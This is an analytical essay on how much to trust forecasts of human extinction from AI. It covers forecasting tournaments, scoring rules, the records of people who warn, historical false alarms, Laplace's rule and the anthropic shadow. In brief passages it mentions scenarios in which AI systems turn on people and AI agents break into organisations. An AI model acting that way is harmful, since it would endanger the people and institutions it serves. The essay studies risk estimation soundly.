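A policymaker's decision can depend on which group they trust. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy asks whether more scientific research is worth having if it also makes engineered pandemics easier. He derives an extra risk of death of 0.0021% a year from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385%, 18 times as much, from the experts' answers. Clancy thinks we should treat the tournament's forecasts as our best guess until a critic shows otherwise. That is reasonable when a decision needs some number, but the two groups' forecasts lead to very different estimates.

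### Why so few people changed their minds

Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say that participants who were carefully weighing evidence should have learned from each other. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

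Misjudging the other participants was a mistake, but the extreme long-range forecasts may not have been. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2050 has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* includes an account by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He had wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman level, but the format made this harder because the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions. Many superforecasters told him that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

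In comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, another participant recalls that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that replies took more than a week. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the 2023 adversarial collaboration had video calls and a single topic, and its two sides barely changed their views either, so a better format would probably not have produced agreement.

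The experts and the superforecasters gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Scientists know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and the two groups used such records in the same way. They disagreed about risks that had no such record. Experts on disasters may just be gloomier people, since participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. But gloominess alone would not explain why the experts agreed with the superforecasters about natural causes.

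The forecasts may also have depended on how the organisers asked for them. Members of the public gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 30 million when asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and would presumably shift much less. But the public's answers differed by a factor of more than a million, and even a small part of that effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between superforecasters and experts.

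Karger also doubts that the participants were representative. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do something else, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most frightened experts may also have stayed out, because the forecasting took 50 hours and they were busy trying to prevent a disaster.

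Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he read the results. He then lowered it to between 20% and 25%, which was still several times the AI experts' median. He remarked that the experts and superforecasters had also refused to defer to each other.

### The 2025 check

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities participants had given to four results in AI. The first three are language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

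| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Each row favours the experts by a factor of two to four. It would be a mistake to multiply the four ratios, which would give about 65, because the results have a common cause. Language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected, and someone who foresaw that would have done well on every row. Together, the four results are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

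Experts in another field made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Specialists may expect fast progress in their own subject, which would explain why they did well on AI and badly on hydrogen.

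Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the rule that the current trend will continue.

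Neither rule is any use for extinction, because people have never gone extinct and both rules simply predict that they won't.

The institute also compared the participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore doesn't support the skeptic's argument that the danger is probably tiny because the best forecasters think so, or the opposing argument that the people who foresaw AI's progress also expect it to end badly. Knowing only that a participant scored well is no reason to change one's own estimate of the risk.

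The most and least worried participants gave similar answers to the short-range questions, so they were bound to get similar scores whichever of them was right about 2100. Karger said in 2024 that he expected a muddled result for this reason. We therefore can't conclude from the scores that forecasting skill is irrelevant to extinction, or that 3% and 0.38% are equally good estimates.

The test was also weak. With 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Scores also depended partly on luck, so answers to 38 questions or fewer give only a rough measure of skill. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, a real correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about extinction would appear as only 0.15, and the institute could easily have missed it.

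### Why rare events are hard to score

Narayanan and Kapoor think more questions of the usual kind would not solve the problem, because exaggerating a very small risk barely worsens a forecaster's score. They use the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. Someone who says 70% gets −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

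Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it, but G never goes below 1%, even if the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. His average score is worse than F's by roughly e², where e is his minimum of 0.01, while luck makes the scores vary far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows as 1/e⁴. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result, each would have to make about a trillion.

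These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get an easier set. In a tournament, people can answer the same questions. F and G then get identical scores whenever the true probability is at least 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. The following calculation for that case is not Narayanan and Kapoor's. For each question, the difference between F's score and G's has

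mean = e²/4

standard deviation ≈ e/2

With e equal to 0.01, the mean is 0.000025 and the standard deviation 0.005. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 times its own standard deviation, so the number of questions is

N = (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

That is about 100,000 questions, a thousandth of a hundred million, but the argument still holds, because the tournament had 172 questions and no one will ever answer 100,000.

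Only about 1,080 of those 108,000 questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, and they provide all the information about G's mistake. A tournament made up entirely of such questions could therefore detect his mistake with about a thousand of them. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable", though nobody could detect it with the questions that forecasters usually answer. A person who did well in such a tournament, having learned to judge the odds of freak storms and bank failures, might still be bad at judging the risk from AI.

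Waiting to see whether humanity goes extinct wouldn't help much either. If people are still here in 2100, that will favour a 0.38% forecast of extinction over a 3% forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring also pushes estimates up. A forecaster who says an event is impossible gets a score of minus infinity if it happens, so they think anyone who is unsure should report the high end of her range. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her best report is about 0.5%, which is near the high end but is also the right probability for someone that unsure, so in this case she has no reason to exaggerate.

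Their objection to reciprocal scoring is better. If no evidence can move forecasters much, scoring them on how well they predict each other's answers may reward them for agreeing with the crowd, and the medians published after 2022 give them an obvious number to copy. In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others also gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to each other a lot, so it may not be a good reason to trust their extinction estimates more.

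### The records of people who warn

A listener can also check the past predictions of the people who are warning her. *AI 2027* makes this fairly easy because its scenario is full of dates and numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the same team in February 2026, judged that most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were on schedule but that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of 2025, but the best score at that point was about 75%.

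At 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. That is a much smaller error than giving the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, but *AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and the graded predictions looked only months ahead. The forecasters also graded themselves, and a stricter judge might give the descriptions lower grades, though the test scores are public. The grades don't cover the events the scenario is famous for, because its AI systems don't turn on people until later.

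Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed Yudkowsky's longer record in a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Around 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky thought that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI system that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Later he argued that a small project might leap suddenly to superintelligence without much computing power, but progress so far has come from large companies spending enormous sums on computing power.

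Garfinkel acknowledges that he chose examples of overconfidence rather than trying to write a balanced history. A balanced history would include forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, while Christiano, who expected steadier progress, settled on about 8%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced in July 2025 that their systems had reached it. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of two, and over that of the tournament's superforecasters by a factor of about seven.

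One correct forecast about a mathematics competition doesn't make up for his early errors, which are more relevant because one of them was a forecast of extinction. Those errors are old and don't refute his current arguments, but they are a good reason to doubt his near-certainty, since he has been very confident about a technological disaster before and was wrong.

Hinton believed for decades that neural networks would eventually learn to do what other methods couldn't, and he was right when most of his colleagues doubted it. But his 2016 remark about radiologists was wrong. He told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been thinking only of how well AI would read images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. By then the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and many of them used AI. Hinton understood neural networks much better than he understood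 how hospitals work. The capability skeptics have made the opposite mistake. They underestimated what models would learn, but were right that society would take longer to change.

### From predicting abilities to predicting harm

Forecasting human extinction requires understanding more than AI progress. Someone who predicts AI progress well has earned trust on the first step of the argument, that developers will build systems far more capable than people. She may also deserve some extra trust on whether such systems will have unintended goals, because both questions depend on how training works. But her record gives us almost no reason to trust her on whether governments would react in time or whether a pandemic could reach every island.

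Forecasters could build a more relevant record by predicting smaller harms, such as how many organisations AI agents will break into next year, how much damage the agents will do, and how long a company will take to notice and stop them. Those questions have answers within months, and they test whether a person can foresee misbehaviour and the response to it, though not whether she can foresee a disaster that nobody survives.

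*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). In 2022, the superforecasters had expected advanced AI, under a different definition, 14 years later than the experts did.

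If the panel is right, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade looks high, because the system he fears would probably arrive later than that. But the institute thinks its typical expert underestimates progress, and models have already done some things years before the panel expected. Someone who gave such a system a 15% chance of existing by 2036 could reach Hubinger's figure only by believing that, if it existed, it would have a two-in-three chance of killing everyone by then. If she raised the 15% to 60% because the panel has underestimated progress, a one-in-six chance would be enough. A good record of predicting benchmarks could justify that increase, but she would need other evidence for the chance that the system would kill everyone.

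## What past warnings of catastrophe show

A single forecaster's record is short, but people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, so a listener might learn more from all those predictions together. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers later settled on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops unharvested. The world did not end that day, or on any other date predicted for its end. Some people argue from this record that those who now predict the end of the world because of AI are probably wrong too.

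The social scientist Ryan Briggs made a version of this argument, which *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* describes and tries to answer. He pointed out that many people have predicted that superior beings would end or transform the world, and that as far as anyone knows they have always been wrong. In a comment on the essay, he explained that his main point was that warnings about AI look to him like a secular version of messianic prophecy, which he considers an exceptional coincidence at the very least. But he also mentioned that the resemblance might arise because people who try to describe something strange and unknown fall back on stories they already know. They would do that whether or not the danger was real.

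The strength of the argument depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. Religious prophecies have a long record of failure. Alarms about new technology have a mixed record, and some were right. In the 1920s, for example, public health scientists correctly warned that lead in petrol would poison people. Only a handful of past warnings came from scientists who built the technology in question. Warnings about AI could belong to any of these classes, since they predict an apocalypse, concern a technology, and come partly from people who helped create it.

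### The argument from coffee

In 2024 Alexander wrote an essay about what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument. Someone had posted a history of fears about coffee and suggested that fears about AI were just as silly. Alexander compared this to concluding that AI must be a fish because someone wrongly believed that halibut weren't fish.

One mistaken fear shows only that people sometimes fear the wrong things, which is already well known. To draw a stronger conclusion, someone would have to show that people panic over nothing more often than they ignore real dangers. Alexander could easily list dangers that people had ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He suspected that nobody had ever made the comparison properly and that it might be impossible. He also noted that a false alarm is almost no evidence if someone went looking for it, but is slight evidence if it was picked at random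 from all past warnings. Even the coffee example is shaky, because kings feared that people would plot revolutions in coffee houses, which did happen.

Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. This example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are wrong about AI.

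Alexander is right about single examples, but the argument from history can draw on many. A fair count of past warnings would be evidence if we could agree on which warnings to count and which of them were wrong.

### Five warnings

People often cite the following cases in arguments about AI. They also cite OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, but OpenAI was worried about misuse, not catastrophe.

| Danger | Who warned | Evidence | Response | Outcome |
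|---|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb sets fire to the atmosphere | Edward Teller, a physicist working on the bomb, in 1942 | A rough calculation that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse | Hans Bethe and other physicists checked the calculation | The Trinity test of July 1945 did not ignite the air |
| Recombinant DNA creates a new disease | Paul Berg and other biologists in the field, in 1974 | Plans to put genes from a tumour virus into gut bacteria, but no accidents | Biologists paused some experiments, then resumed under safety rules | No known outbreak |
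| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Paul Ehrlich, a biologist known for his work on butterflies, in 1968 | Population growth that seemed to be outrunning the food supply | Farmers planted better crops and governments promoted birth control | Famines killed a few million people |
| Industrial gases destroy the ozone layer | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, in 1974 | Laboratory chemistry and a model of the upper atmosphere | Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases | A hole opened over Antarctica and is slowly recovering |
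| The Large Hadron Collider destroys the Earth | A few people outside the project, two of whom sued in 2008 | Speculation about tiny black holes and strange forms of matter | Physicists reviewed the risk and went ahead | No harm since collisions began in 2009 |

Of the five predicted harms, only damage to the ozone layer happened on roughly the predicted scale. But these are famous cases that people chose to use in arguments, so one in five is not an estimate of how often warnings are right.

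The reasons the other dangers didn't materialise are more useful. Physicists could settle by calculation whether the atmosphere would catch fire. A fire could spread only if burning nitrogen released energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away, and they found that the gas would lose energy faster. Teller, who had raised the alarm, helped write a report explaining this in 1946. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

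Such calculations can go wrong even in physics. In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The good outcome at Trinity therefore doesn't prove that the calculation about igniting the atmosphere was as reliable as it needed to be.

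The biologists' worries also faded as they learned more. They ended their pause after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and American officials relaxed the safety rules within a few years as experiments proved safer than expected. AI researchers' estimates of the risk have not fallen, and Hinton and Bengio became more worried as the systems improved. Trinity and Asilomar are not enough to conclude that insiders' fears usually fade when they investigate them.

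### Dangers that people averted

A warning about a real danger can look like a false alarm if it leads people to prevent the disaster, since in both cases the disaster doesn't happen.

The ozone layer is the clearest example of a danger averted. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, two years before countries agreed the Montreal Protocol, so the damage had already begun when they acted. In a later simulation by NASA scientists and colleagues, two thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065 without controls. Yet a 1994 book by Joseph Bast and two coauthors treated the danger as a false alarm. If governments had banned CFCs in 1974, nobody would have seen a hole, and the book would have been much harder to refute.

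Ehrlich's forecast was wrong, even if the danger was partly real. His defenders could claim, with some truth, that better crops averted his famine too, because food production did have to grow a great deal to feed twice as many people. But Ehrlich had written that hundreds of millions would starve whatever emergency programmes anyone began, and farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting high-yield wheat when his book came out. If he had said only that famine would follow unless farmers grew more food, the good harvests would not have proved him wrong.

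Yudkowsky and Soares warn about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, so if no one ever built one, that would not prove them right or wrong.

One way to distinguish a false alarm from an averted danger is to see what happened where nobody responded. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner describe an example from January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million Americans got the vaccine before officials suspended the programme.

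The epidemic never came. The vaccine can't have been the reason, because most Americans didn't get it and swine flu didn't reappear anywhere else in the world that winter either. But the vaccine probably caused some cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

Warnings about superintelligence would be difficult to check this way. If one careless developer could endanger everyone, there would be no unaffected country for comparison. If AI companies slowed down and nothing terrible followed, people could argue for decades about whether the warnings had been wrong or had prevented a catastrophe.

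### How often alleged false alarms are false

Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) comes closest to the comparison Alexander thought nobody had made. The agency's first report with that title, from 2001, covered only cases in which people ignored warnings of real dangers. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

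For the second report, Hansen and Tickner searched for cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found 88 by reading books and articles by critics of environmental regulation and interviewing people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, or against national reviews and journal articles if there were no international ones.

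They counted a case as a *regulatory false positive* only if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The numbers below come from adding up their list of cases.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
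| Authorities never regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false positives were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of a false alarm is no reason to avoid precautions.

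The 88 cases came from people who were trying to find false alarms, so we would expect more false alarms among them than in a random set of warnings. That makes finding only 4 more impressive. But this count understates how many of the warnings were wrong, because its definition of a false alarm excludes any warning that the authorities sensibly ignored. One of these was the clearly false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. If we count all 11 unregulated cases as false and leave out the 32 uncertain ones, the share rises to 15 in 56, or about 27%. That is probably a little high, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

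The classification is also disputed. The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) replied that the study labelled many uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating doubtful statistical associations as proof of cause and taking regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions at face value. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent danger as real, which would explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but still trust their main finding.

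Even with Cox's objections, the study is good evidence against the idea that alarms about health and the environment are usually false. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because most of the 88 cases concerned substances or products that scientists could study directly, and none was a warning that everyone would die.

### Tornado warnings

A warning system can be wrong most of the time and still be worth heeding. Roughly seven in ten tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In a comment on Schneier's *The Problem of False Alarms*, a trained storm spotter explains that nobody can know whether a tornado will touch down until it does. Forecasters issue a warning once conditions are right for a tornado, because if they waited until they were sure, people would have no time to take shelter.

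With seven false alarms for every three real tornadoes, a family that spends half an hour in the basement after each warning will spend less than two hours there per real tornado. That is little time to give up for protection that might save their lives, even though most tornadoes miss most of the houses in the warned area. The family would be foolish to ignore the next warning because the last two were false.

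People seem to respond less to warnings after many false alarms. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared places where different shares of recent warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for other causes, but they didn't observe how people responded to the warnings, so something else about those places might explain part of the difference. Still, it would not be surprising if people who had sheltered unnecessarily several times were slower to do it again.

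People who warn about AI face the same problem. Coxon said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If they aren't, many people will take the next warning less seriously, although a missed date would be only weak evidence about what a more capable system might do later. The comparison with tornadoes is less helpful for deciding whether to heed the warning. Pausing AI development would be a far greater sacrifice than spending half an hour in a basement, and tornado forecasters, unlike people who warn about AI, know how often their warnings come true.

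### Twenty false warnings and Laplace's rule

There is a simple formula for estimating how often something happens from a short record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if an event has happened s times in n trials, and we start with no idea how common it is, the probability that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose people have given twenty warnings of human extinction and none has come true. Then s is 0, n is 20, and the probability that the next warning is right is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

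This is a surprisingly high number for an argument that is meant to be reassuring. It is close to Carlsmith's original 5%, and to the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Anyone who thinks that 5% is an absurd chance of catastrophe will need more than twenty failed prophecies to show it. (Hansen and Tickner's 4 in 88 is also exactly 1/22, but that is a coincidence. It is the share of *alleged* false alarms that were false, whereas Laplace's figure is the chance that a new warning is *true*.)

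The figure of 4.5% depends on several doubtful assumptions, including the number of past warnings. If we count only five serious ones, the rule gives 1/7, or 14%. If we count 200, including those of minor prophets, it gives about 0.5%. There is no agreed list, so a person can get almost any small number by choosing which warnings to include.

The rule also assumes that the warnings are similar and independent. If all twenty came from preachers who had read the same passage of the Bible, they would be more like one failure than twenty. And if the next warning comes from people with better evidence, its chance of being right may be quite different. Laplace applied the rule to whether the sun would rise tomorrow, and added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests. Similarly, someone who understands a new danger well should rely mostly on that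 understanding.

The least plausible assumption is the starting estimate. Laplace's rule treats every possible rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, so it gives the first warning a 50% chance of being right. Hardly anyone would believe a stranger's prediction of the end of the world that readily. Suppose someone instead starts by giving such warnings an average chance of one in a thousand, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen 998 of them fail under Laplace's rule. Seeing the twenty prophets fail would lower her estimate only from 0.1% to 0.098%, so most of her doubt would come from what she believed beforehand.

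The usual lists of failed warnings also leave out the harmless technologies that nobody said would kill everyone, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. Suppose there have been 1,000 harmless technologies and serious people gave extinction warnings about 20 of them. The false-alarm rate would be 2%. If such people would warn about a truly dangerous technology 90% of the time, a warning would be 45 times as likely for a dangerous technology as for a harmless one. A listener who had put the chance of danger at 0.1% would then raise it to about 4.3%. A new warning would be strong evidence even though all 20 earlier ones were false.

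### Nobody can look back on human extinction

Another problem with counting extinction warnings is that if one had been correct, no one would be left to remember it. The record would therefore contain only false alarms, however reliable the warnings were. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this effect in a 2010 paper on natural disasters and called it the *anthropic shadow*. Suppose that a supervolcano erupts in some period with probability P, and that people survive an eruption with probability Q. The probability that survivors will find an eruption in their past is then

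PQ / (PQ + 1 − P)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is about 9%. Survivors who judged the danger by their own history would therefore tend to think that eruptions were much rarer than they are. If nobody could survive an eruption, observers would never find one in their past, whatever its true probability. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in history-based estimates of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone. If they are right, the fact that no warning of extinction has come true should not reassure us.

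The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake. He accepts that survivors will find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But he points out that people are more likely to survive for a long time if disasters are rare, so their survival is evidence of a low rate. In his model these two effects cancel out, and over a long enough history the observed rate is a good guide to the true one.

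He illustrates the disagreement with a study of diet. Suppose a researcher looks for ten people who are at least 100 years old and eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that is not evidence about the diet, because he chose them for having survived. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had lived to 100, that would be good evidence that the diet was healthy. Neither group of centenarians could include someone who had died of a heart attack, but the second group is evidence because it was surprising that all ten reached 100.

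Suppose humanity's chance of extinction each century is 1% on one theory and 50% on another. The chance of surviving twenty centuries is then about 82% on the first and one in a million on the second. Thomas would count our survival as overwhelming evidence for the first theory. Ćirković and colleagues would object that nobody could have observed anything but survival.

An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports Thomas. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, and they all miss. She could not have observed her own death, but it would be strange for her to conclude that her survival needs no explanation. She has good reason to think they missed on purpose.

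The comparison isn't perfect, because the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas most people alive today would never have been born if humanity had died out long ago. To address this, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She would exist whatever happened on Earth, so she can estimate the rate of eruptions from the Earth's history in the ordinary way. Thomas argues that a person on Earth with the same information should reach the same estimate. This seems right, though philosophers still disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist.

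A common argument for the safety of particle accelerators is that cosmic rays have hit the Earth for billions of years, with more energy than the accelerators' collisions, without destroying it. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom objected that we would find ourselves on a surviving planet however often planets were destroyed. When physicists reviewed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, they also cited the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which cosmic rays hit too. Astronomers would still be here to notice if those stars had disappeared, so this argument works even if Thomas is wrong.

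We can do something similar here by looking at warnings of deadly disasters that would leave survivors. People would have been around to confirm the famine Ehrlich predicted, and they did confirm the loss of ozone. A record of such warnings therefore avoids the anthropic shadow, though it is less directly about extinction.

If Thomas is right, the past is evidence about risks that people have already run. But nobody had a superintelligence during those twenty centuries, so humanity's survival is very weak evidence of what would happen if someone built one.

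### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past cases are similar enough to extinction from AI to give a useful probability of it. They contrast this with coin tosses, where past tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for selling insurance. Finding good comparisons is harder for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could have compared it to failed negotiations, to countries leaving international agreements, or to forced changes of currency.

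Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much harder to forecast than these. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. But we can't use these comparisons to predict whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

Even plentiful data on past disasters may not support an estimate of the chance of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years, but titotal warns readers not to take this number seriously. The death tolls in the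 data span about three powers of ten, and the calculation extends them by another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the result could be 1,000 times lower. With AI, there are far fewer deaths to count, and they involve systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor may go too far in saying that there is *no* reference class, and they admit that the difference is one of degree. Loose comparisons can still provide weak evidence. Someone who thinks AI warnings resemble religious prophecies should lower her estimate of the risk a little, while someone who thinks building a superintelligence resembles the arrival of a more capable species should raise it, since such arrivals have often gone badly for the species already there. But people usually choose the comparison that fits what they already believe, and they can't use history to determine which one is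 right.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument mainly at people who give high estimates, such as 10%, and want governments to act on them. But it applies equally to low estimates based on history. If nothing in the past is similar enough to AI to support an estimate of 10%, then the example of Miller's followers can't support an estimate of nearly zero. A skeptic who argues that AI has no precedent can still say that nobody has shown the risk to be high, but she can't consistently say that past doomsday predictions show it to be low.

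## Combining conflicting evidence and deciding how to act

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. Others reply that governments have to decide what to do about AI anyway, and will decide better with a rough estimate than with none.

### Whether governments should use a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government must therefore justify its restrictions to the public, and it needs a stronger justification if a restriction is burdensome or hurts some people much more than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing open-weight models. The people and companies that benefit from these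 models would certainly lose something, in return for protection against a danger that may not exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor think neither past cases nor forecasters' records can justify a probability of extinction from AI, so the justification would have to come from a theory. For asteroids, scientists have a theory that lets them use thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would ruin the world's agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

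Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that numbers make the discussion clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose number was about a thousand times lower. They think experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and policymakers then interpret those numbers just as vaguely.

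Scott Alexander has defended numerical estimates in several essays. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he criticises the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI and that we should "take the plunge". Alexander thinks this amounts to saying that we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no past cases or theory to go on, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship was nothing to worry about.

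Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do something about AI, so they don't make Cowen's argument, but they advise against restricting AI development. Unless restrictions would fail or backfire, a government's decision to follow this advice makes sense only if the risk is below some level. Refusing to name that level makes the decision harder for others to check.

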